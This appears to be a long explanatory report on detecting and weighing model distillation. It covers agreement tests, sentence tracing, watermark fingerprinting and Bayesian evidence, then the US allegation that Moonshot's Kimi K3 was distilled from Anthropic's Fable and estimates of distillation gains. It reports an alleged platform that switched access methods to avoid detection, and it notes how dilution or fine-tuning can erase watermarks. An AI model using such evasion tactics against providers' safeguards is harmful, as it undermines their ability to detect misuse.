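
Finding the teacher was harder. DeepSeek's API returned no probabilities, so Wu and colleagues sampled DeepSeek-V3's first token 24 times for each prompt. They then measured how often the first tokens from 13 smaller models matched DeepSeek-V3's most common one.

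| Model | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 | Distilled by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 0.86 | No |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 0.85 | No |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 14B | 0.85 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | No |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.79 | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.77 | Yes |
| Phi-4 | 0.73 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | No |

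The four students averaged 0.82 and the other nine models 0.72, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.13). Qwen3 agreed with DeepSeek-V3 more than any of the four students did, so an investigator who accused the model with the highest agreement would have wrongly accused Qwen3. The scores in the table distinguish Chinese developers' models from the rest much better than they distinguish students from non-students.

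Wu and colleagues attribute the cluster to training data shared by the Chinese developers. The results on Chinese prompts fit this explanation, since in a related comparison Qwen models overlapped with each other 6.2 times as much as with Llama on those prompts. Training on answers from the same American teachers could also make the models alike, and the scores can't distinguish the two causes. The students had learned from DeepSeek-R1, but Wu and colleagues compared them with V3, which has the same base model as R1 but different later training. A test against R1 itself might have found a clearer difference.

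In one comparison that avoids the cluster, R1-Distill-Llama 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of the prompts, while the Llama model it started from agreed on 69%. Something in the later training must therefore have moved the student towards DeepSeek. Distillation is an obvious explanation, but this is a single pair with no control. A suitable control would be the same Llama model fine-tuned on similar problems with answers from a different teacher. If that model also moved ten points towards DeepSeek, the shift would be evidence of the kind of training, not of the teacher.

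### Tracing sentences to a known teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compare a student with its starting point in much more detail. They let a distilled model solve problems, split its reasoning traces into sentences, and calculate how probable each sentence is according to three models: the teacher, the original student before distillation, and the distilled student. For a sentence of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the sentence's probability is the geometric mean

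$$P = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right)$$

Taking the mean keeps long sentences from scoring low just because they are long. It also allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

These made-up sentences show how the classification works if a difference above 0.1 between teacher and original student counts as large and differences of up to 0.05 among all three models count as negligible.

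| Sentence | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.70 | From the teacher |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.58 | From the original student |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.80 | Already in both, boosted by distillation |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | Already in both, unchanged |

Liu and colleagues applied this to three distilled models, two of them from DeepSeek, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, more than 70% of the sentences either came from the teacher or were boosted by distillation. The teacher's sentences were most common near the beginning of a trace, where the model analyses the question and plans its solution. In the DeepSeek models, they were also more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

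This method comes closest to testing whether one model taught another, but Liu and colleagues already knew which model was the teacher. They wanted to explain what distillation had changed, so they didn't need a false-positive rate. The method attributes Sentence 1 to the teacher because the teacher assigns it a much higher probability than the original student does. Another capable reasoning model might assign it just as high a probability. To turn the method into a test for an unknown teacher, researchers would have to run it with control teachers and measure how many sentences it attributes to each.

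The test also requires a lot of access. The investigator must know which model the suspect started from, which a weight comparison can sometimes establish. The investigator then needs the probabilities that the suspect, its starting model and the alleged teacher each assign to supplied text. If the alleged teacher is Claude or a GPT model, the provider would probably have to calculate the teacher's probabilities.

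### Marks placed in the answers beforehand

The tests described so far detect resemblances that arise without deliberate marking, so they need control models. A provider can instead put a statistical mark into its answers before anyone collects them, then check whether a suspect model has learned it.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) starts from a watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. At each position in an answer, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a list of favoured tokens, say half of the vocabulary. The software adds a small bonus to the raw scores of those tokens before it picks the next token. Because the list keeps changing, it looks random without the key. Marked text contains more favoured tokens than ordinary text, where they make up about half of the total.

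The mark does little harm when several words would do equally well. If a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and only "large" is on the list, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of "large" from 50% to 73%. But the mark can cause errors when only one word is right. In the earlier example, the model completed "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time and with one of three wrong cities 10% of the time. If the list contains the wrong cities but not Canberra, the same bonus raises the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 23%.

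In watermarked answers, favoured tokens appear slightly too often after the contexts that select them. Ordinary next-token training on those answers therefore gives a student model a weaker version of the same preference, even though its developer never sees the list of favoured tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) demonstrated this effect. "Radioactive" means that the watermark leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on the text.

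To test a suspect, the provider gives it many pieces of text with different endings and counts how often its next token is on the list for that ending. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are favoured, where chance would give 5,000. The standard deviation of a chance count is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so

$$z = \frac{5200 - 5000}{50} = 4$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.00003. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula, in which *n* is the number of tokens, *g* the observed share of favoured tokens and *γ* the expected share:

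$$p = e^{-2n(g - \gamma)^2}$$

For the same counts it gives e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, which would still pass a threshold corrected for 20 comparisons. Detecting a weaker preference takes far more text. If the favoured share were 50.5% instead of 52%, the provider would need 160,000 tokens to reach the same *z*.

This test doesn't depend on a choice of control models, because its null hypothesis is that the suspect's answers are unrelated to the key. Two models with identical training data may resemble each other closely, but neither will follow a list that a third party drew at random unless it has been exposed to text marked with that list. The test is valid only if the provider chooses the key in advance. A provider that tried 1,000 keys afterwards would expect one to give a p-value below 0.001 by chance. An auditor should therefore ask for proof of which key the provider used, and when.

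Xu and colleagues try to get a stronger mark in the student for the same damage to the teacher's answers. They adapted a technique that its inventors had meant for making answers less useful as training data. Since the provider doesn't know what model will be trained on its answers, a third model acts as a stand-in for the student. If *q*ₜ is the probability the stand-in gives to token *t*, and *L* is the total probability of all favoured tokens, the adjustment is

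$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(1 - L) \ \text{if } t \text{ is favoured}, \qquad \Delta_t = -\,q_t\,L \ \text{if it is not}$$

The provider multiplies this by a chosen strength and adds it to the teacher's score. The scores of likely tokens change most, and those of unlikely tokens hardly at all, because a student most readily absorbs a preference among likely tokens. In the example, suppose the stand-in has the same probabilities as the teacher. A strength of 2 then raises the chance of "large" from 50% to 73%, as before, but raises the chance of a wrong capital only from 10% to about 13%, compared with 23% for the simple watermark.

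The experiments covered school mathematics, open-ended conversation and Python programming. On the mathematics problems, with both methods set so that the teacher was equally accurate, the p-value for detecting the student was 0.01 with the new method and 0.09 with the simple watermark. Xu and colleagues also report an advantage in the other two areas, and when the stand-in's architecture differed from the student's. With the new method, a stronger mark still lowers the p-value but disturbs the answers more. A p-value of 0.01 would be suggestive in a test of one suspect, but it would fail the corrected threshold if the provider had tested 20.

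A commercial student may be harder to detect than these. Its developer may mix the marked answers with much other text, which would probably dilute the preference. Kuditipudi and colleagues also point to earlier work in which fine-tuning often destroyed a watermark in a model's weights. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the provider's answers. A provider also can't mark answers it has already sent, so the method can't settle disputes about models trained before the marking began.

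A mark identifies whose text a model learned from, but not who collected it. The developer may have sent the requests itself, bought the answers from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or gathered them unknowingly from web pages. If OpenAI had marked the answers in the Alpaca dataset, any model trained on the published examples could carry the mark. A provider could use separate keys for different groups of customers to narrow down where the text leaked, but each key would then mark less text and be harder to detect.

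## Combining the evidence in a disputed case

An investigator rarely has a single decisive finding. The evidence may instead be suspicious account records, a black-box result and a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong name, each of which could have an innocent explanation. Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability theory, is one way to combine such findings.

### Turning findings into a probability

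The investigator starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of distillation before considering the findings. Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of 20%. Each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{distillation})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no distillation})}$$

Suppose distilling the teacher makes a black-box result six times as likely and the model's use of the teacher's name 1.5 times as likely. Prior odds of 1/4 then become 1/4 × 6 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

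Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the findings are independent once we know whether the developer distilled the teacher. They may not be, because training on web pages full of the teacher's answers could make a model both resemble the teacher and use its name. If this could explain both findings, a cautious investigator counts only the black-box result, which gives odds of 1.5 and a probability of 60%.

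The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability | With the black-box result only | With both findings, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 24% | 32% |
| 20% | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 86% | 90% |

A prior of 1% might suit a model that an investigator picked from hundreds because it scored highest, while 50% might suit a model whose developer has admitted distilling the same teacher before. The prior has to come from facts other than the findings, so an investigator who sets it from a provider's account records can't count those records again as a finding. Since readers will have different priors, an auditor's report should give the likelihood ratios separately.

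### Comparing the rival explanations

"No distillation" covers several different situations. In this made-up example, direct distillation means the developer collected the teacher's answers itself. The percentages average out to the ratios of 6 and 1.5 used above.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the black-box result | Chance of using the teacher's name | After the black-box result | After both findings |
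|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct distillation | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| A shared public dataset of the teacher's answers | 10% | 30% | 60% | 15% | 16% |
| Model-written text on the web | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% | 18% |
| A similar training recipe | 20% | 4% | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| Chance | 10% | 2% | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |

The fifth column is each prior multiplied by the chance of the black-box result, divided by the total of these products. For direct distillation, the product is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 and the total is 0.20, which gives 0.60.

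The final probability of direct distillation is 64%, not 69%. The black-box result has already made chance and a similar recipe unlikely, and nearly all the remaining explanations would lead the model to use the teacher's name. Finding the name therefore multiplies the odds of direct distillation by only about 1.2. Even the 64% figure assumes that the two findings are independent within each row, which is doubtful for web text.

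The table also separates two questions that people often confuse. For a provider who wants to know whether the developer harvested its answers, the relevant figure is 64%. A buyer who wants to know whether the model trained on a collection of the teacher's answers, whoever gathered them, can add the figure for the public dataset to get 80%.

### What the US government claims about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits architectural changes and "refined training and data recipes". Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July and left the training details for a technical report.

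On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, made the accusation on X. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" for K3's development, he wrote, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He didn't publish the information, and Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence.

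The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in their advisory of 8 September, but their section on Moonshot doesn't include the number of exchanges, the dates of the Fable collection or any test results. Anthropic, which should have the best records, hasn't publicly confirmed the claim.

The release dates limit how Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, its safety documentation, on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but probably too little for Fable to have contributed much to K3's pre-training, which usually takes months for a model of that size. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. Even if that is true, Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in a later round of fine-tuning.

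### What Moonshot and the Chinese government reply

Moonshot had not responded when NDTV reported the accusation, but later in July it denied creating K3 by distillation. A company could truthfully make that denial even if it had used Claude's answers in one stage of training.

The technical report describes a form of distillation that was apparently internal. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on examples. It then used reinforcement learning to make nine expert models, specialised by subject and reasoning effort, and finally used "multi-teacher on-policy distillation". The order of the stages suggests that the teachers were these nine experts, so the phrase isn't an admission that Moonshot distilled Claude. If Moonshot used Fable's answers, the most obvious place for them is the initial fine-tuning,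 so an auditor should ask who or what wrote those examples.

China's Commerce Ministry argued that the US claims lack evidence and ignore how soon Chinese models come out after American ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry rejects the accusation while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The short interval between releases is a reasonable argument against heavy dependence on Fable, but not against dependence on older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

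### What independent tests of K3 found

Soon after K3's release, a screenshot of it introducing itself as Claude spread on social media. One screenshot is poor evidence because people share striking answers and not ordinary ones. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers from MATS, an AI safety training programme, repeatedly asked K3 and six other models what they were. On 17 July, K3 claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 runs with no instructions, while none of the other six named another developer's model. With so few runs, K3's true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

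By 20 July, K3 gave its own name in all 10 runs. If the rate had still been 40%, this would have happened less than 1% of the time, so Moonshot had probably changed something on its servers. The change isn't evidence of guilt, because any company would correct its product's name. But it means nobody can repeat the original test through the API, so investigators should save dated copies of the answers.

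Ryan Greenblatt ran a larger test with control models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* identifies him as chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the MATS researchers, his Qwen and GPT controls produced no claims to be Claude in 48 samples each. But most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing of the question, so the size of the effect depends on which phrasings the tester includes.

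Greenblatt also found that when he wrote the beginning of K3's answer, K3 continued with dated version names such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Real Claude models never call themselves by these names, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's ordinary descriptions of itself. Programmers use such names in code to choose a model, so K3 could have learned them from Moonshot's own records of requests to Claude or from public code. The example also names Opus 4.5, not Fable 5.

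Naming errors are common among other models too. *Some models don't identify with their official name* put 32 prompts to each of 102 models, and only 64 consistently gave their official names. Kimi K2.5 failed to do so 39% of the time, and other users had already seen it claim to be Claude. Cursor was building on K2.5 by March, months before Fable 5 came out, so Fable can't explain K2.5's behaviour. Whatever caused it could have affected K3 as well. K3's use of Claude's name is therefore some evidence of training on Claude-related text, but almost no evidence of training on Fable.

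The MATS researchers also looked at style, counting phrases and punctuation in answers to the same scenarios:

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| "Genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

K3 doesn't write much like Sonnet here. This result would be less likely if K3 had trained on many of Claude's conversational answers, so its likelihood ratio is below 1 and it should lower the odds of distillation. It's hard to say by how much, because the researchers chose the phrases by hand and compared K3 with Sonnet, not Fable, and because a model trained on Claude's solutions to programming problems might not have picked up its conversational style.

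K3 did resemble Claude in some ways. It almost never lied in scenarios that rewarded lying, and its answers to personality questionnaires matched Sonnet's on seven of eight measures. But GPT-5.2 was just as honest, and GLM matched Sonnet's personality scores almost as well. Without those comparisons, both results would have looked like evidence of descent from Claude.

Tests of ability add little evidence about whether K3 was distilled. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the British and American government AI institutes found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. A student model can be weaker than its teacher, so this is at most weak evidence against distillation. Strong performance wouldn't be much evidence for it either. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do better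 on benchmarks than in practical use, but training aimed at benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

### What an outsider can conclude about K3

It is plausible that K3 was trained on some text written by Claude, and perhaps likely given Anthropic's records of Moonshot's earlier requests. The public evidence doesn't show how much, or whether Moonshot collected it directly. The narrower claim, that a significant amount came from Fable 5, rests almost entirely on the US government's word.

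The government's claim is evidence, but investigators should count it only once. Suppose the government would be three times as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the probability rises to 43%. Treating Kratsios's post and the September advisory as independent findings would raise it to 69%, but both may rest on the same information. The mistakes in the advisory's lists of teachers are a reason to use a ratio below three. OpenAI's accusation of 30 September (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*) doesn't support the government's claim, because it concerns a different teacher.

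The Insider suggested that publishing K3's weights might clarify its origins. Comparing them with Claude's wouldn't reveal distillation, but outsiders with the weights can run K3 without Moonshot's added instructions and read its token probabilities. Anthropic could then calculate the probability that Fable, older Claude models and several unrelated teachers each assign to K3's reasoning. If Fable assigned it a much higher probability than all the others did, that would be the first public finding to bear directly on the distillation claim. Moonshot could provide even better evidence by showing an independent auditor its fine-tuning data.

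### How much proof each decision needs

Whether 43% or 69% is enough depends on what the investigator proposes to do. Let *p* be the probability of distillation, *W* the cost of acting against an innocent developer and *M* the cost of failing to act against one that did distil. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

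$$p > \frac{W}{W + M}$$

The cost ratios below are illustrative, and each organisation would have to estimate its own.

| Decision | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Cost if a real case goes unanswered | *W* : *M* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | An awkward exchange; lost goodwill | The developer continues collecting answers | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| Refusal to buy | The buyer gives up a cheaper or better model | The buyer depends on a model of unknown ancestry | 2 : 3 | 40% |
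| Public accusation | Lasting damage to the accused; the accuser loses credibility | Other buyers and providers remain unaware | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Sanction | Lost business for the developer and its customers; possible retaliation | The developer keeps its gains, and others may copy it | 19 : 1 | 95% |

The 69% probability in the example would justify a private warning or a refusal to buy, but not a public accusation. With a prior of 5%, the same two findings would justify only the warning.

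Errors also add up over many cases. If a regulator sanctioned 20 developers, each with a 95% probability of having distilled a model, it should expect to punish one innocent developer. If the probability were 69%, it should expect to punish about six. A regulator that demanded near certainty would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would rarely act against developers that keep their training data private.

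A private approach can also produce better evidence. Upstage answered the accusation about Solar Open in only a day, so a private enquiry could have exposed the error without a public dispute. But if a suspect might destroy records after a warning, a regulator may need to secure them first.

Sanctions against Moonshot would affect many people besides its developers. According to the Commerce Ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The ministry promises to take "all measures necessary" if harmful action is taken. A sanction also requires establishing how Moonshot obtained Claude's answers and whether it did so unlawfully, since K3 could have learned from Claude through a public dataset.

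The public evidence gives a buyer good reason to ask Moonshot where K3's fine-tuning examples came from, and a cautious buyer might decline to buy without an answer. But an outsider couldn't responsibly state as fact, on that evidence, that K3 descends from Fable. The US government may hold account records that justify a much higher probability than 43%. Before imposing a sanction, it could let an independent reviewer with security clearance examine any such records and any reply from Moonshot.

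## Estimating how much a student gains from its teacher

Even if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, K3 might have been almost as good without them. The gain from distillation is the difference between the model a developer trained and the one it would have trained otherwise, and developers rarely train both.

The size of the gain also depends on what the developer would have done instead. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. It would have scored 50 without fine-tuning and 65 after fine-tuning on answers written by paid experts. The gain is 20 points compared with no fine-tuning and 5 points compared with using the experts' answers. People who disagree about how much Chinese models gained from American ones often assume different alternatives.

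### The case for a large gain

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation is the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, based on the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports an example from the agencies' advisory, which says that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. This evidence doesn't measure how much distillation improved the models.

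The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues the case more fully in *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). It points out that the accused companies are technically skilled and compete in a harsh market, so they would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. It also thinks they may lack a good substitute, because China's industry for selling expert-written training data is less developed.

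CNAS's most important argument is that the gains compound. Reinforcement learning can reward a student only for problems it sometimes solves. Suppose a student makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 1.6% chance of solving a given problem at least once. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%. The student then has far more problems to learn from, and its developer can use the new solutions to train the next model.

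The argument from investment is weaker. The investment shows that the companies expected a benefit, but a modest one would be enough if collecting answers is cheap. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the review published by The Straits Times, that a team can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it in training.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", and the foreign ministry credited China's own scientific strength, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

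### The case for a limited gain

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which builds the open Olmo models, responded to Anthropic's February allegations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He judged each campaign by its size and the content of its requests. He guessed that a small team had sent DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges and expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens. He considered that enough to "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training, since his own team had fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens.

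Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly make a student worse, so a developer has to work out whose answers help. Reinforcement learning also uses most of its computation to generate the student's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Lambert's view is an experienced developer's judgement, and he doesn't calculate a percentage.

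In a post from summer 2026, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A frontier model's solutions could give the student a start, but the developer would still need to filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. The best teacher is often smaller than one would expect. He thinks distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

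Beren (2026) similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts to write solutions but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. He also points out that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model from its pre-trained base by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. A developer can therefore do without a teacher at that stage, but the model may still have gained from OpenAI's models, because the web pages used to train its base contained their answers.

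Both writers have first-hand knowledge of the work, but they also have an interest in the matter. Beren's company, Zyphra, distils other models, and Lambert used model-written data for Olmo 3. Helen Toner, who leads the research centre CSET, reached a similar conclusion in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely, and that its role is unclear from public information.

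### What the experiments found

Early experiments suggested that students learned mostly style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of ability, the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks their training examples covered well. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding examples.

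Those students learned from ordinary chatbot answers. Reasoning traces can have a much larger effect, as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *s1*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on traces from a Google Gemini model, then tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training examples | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen model) | 8 |
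| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for difficulty, variety and quality | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

Training on a thousand well-chosen examples worked almost as well as training on 59,000, with 15 of 30 test problems solved compared with 16, though a difference that small isn't reliable. A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught Qwen to make better use of what it had learned in pre-training. The same examples might do little for a weaker model.

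In DeepSeek's comparison on the same competition, distillation easily beat reinforcement learning. This need not contradict Lambert and Beren, because the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a student can get these skills cheaply once another developer has paid for the training that produced them.

Alibaba made a closer comparison in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It took a model with 8 billion weights, already trained on a larger model's text, and trained it further in two separate ways. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Training it to match a larger Qwen model's token probabilities on the student's own answers raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. Alibaba had this teacher's weights,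 so the result probably overstates what Alibaba could gain from Claude through an API.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares DeepSeek's student models of different sizes. For R1, the weights column counts only the weights the model uses for each token.

| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate science) |
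|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reaches 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that reported only the MATH result could make distillation look nearly complete.

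Epoch AI also estimated how much computation distillation saves, by working out how much pre-training a model would need to match a student's score without it. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and far larger on MATH. Epoch AI also looked at other models to see whether the saving extends beyond a few benchmarks. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but its developers had made other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. People preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that Epoch AI treats as distilled, in only about 56% of head-to-head votes.

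From this, Epoch AI "weakly" infers that distillation generally reduces the computation a developer needs several-fold, which probably wouldn't make up for having a tenth of a rival's computation. If that is right, distillation is a major help to a company short of chips, but not enough for it to catch up with the leaders.

### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so any estimate of the number of tokens depends on the average length of an exchange. The table assumes 2,000 tokens per exchange for the smallest and largest of Anthropic's counts.

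| | DeepSeek, February: 150,000 exchanges | Alibaba, September: 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated tokens | 0.3 billion | 302 billion |
| Compared with about 4 billion tokens, enough to distil R1 according to Epoch AI | 7.5% | 75 times as many |
| Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set of 20 billion | 1.5% | 15 times as many |
| Compared with DeepSeek-V3's pre-training on 14.8 trillion | 0.002% | 2% |

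Alibaba's total is huge for fine-tuning but small for pre-training. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, the total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or between a tenth and a quarter of V3's pre-training data. DeepSeek's total would be 1.5 to 3.8 billion, close to the amount that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. That volume is not negligible, so Lambert's conclusion has to rest on the purpose of the exchanges. In many of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones.

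CNAS, by contrast, overstates the amount of data. It divides Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens equally among the three companies in Anthropic's February report and says each share exceeds R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". But CNAS puts that set at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. The shares also weren't equal, since DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges.

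Even an exact token count wouldn't measure how much a student gains from its teacher. A coding agent typically sends the conversation so far with every request, so a total that includes the requests counts much of the text repeatedly. A grading exchange may produce only a score, and developers discard many answers because they are wrong or too similar to others. The *s1* experiment shows that a small collection can matter a great deal and that adding more can matter little. An auditor should ask a developer how many of the teacher's tokens remained after filtering and how often the student trained on them.

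### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A White House memo of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Lambert gives the older example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes this largely to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

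A developer can give a student better examples than its teacher usually produces by checking the teacher's answers and training only on the correct ones. If a teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts, eight independent attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one correct solution. Selecting answers this way works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check them. The developer can also combine several teachers and add reinforcement learning.

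In Moonshot's own benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But Moonshot chose the tests, and K3's lead over Opus would show a student overtaking its teacher only if Opus had been its teacher.

### What happens if access ends

A student keeps what it has learned after its developer loses access to the teacher. It needs another source only to learn something new, such as the abilities of the teacher's successor. Kratsios, the White House official, argued in April that capabilities built on distillation may not last as providers get better at stopping it, Axios reported. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who had distilled o1 similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

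Chinese developers would still have substitutes if they lost access to American models. CNAS notes that once one company has trained on an American model's answers, others can distil that company's model. Beren thinks a developer could also generate many answers with its own model and train on the best, though this takes more computation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data.

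Future releases could test that prediction. If providers managed to cut off access, models from independents such as Moonshot and MiniMax should fall behind those from ByteDance and Alibaba. If all four companies were set back by a similar amount, that would suggest the large groups' own data was a poorer substitute than Interconnected expects.

### What the four-month lag can show

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The uncertainty ranges of those two scores overlap considerably, so the lag of any single model is approximate.

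According to a separate Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two measures cover different groups, since Google and OpenAI also publish open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

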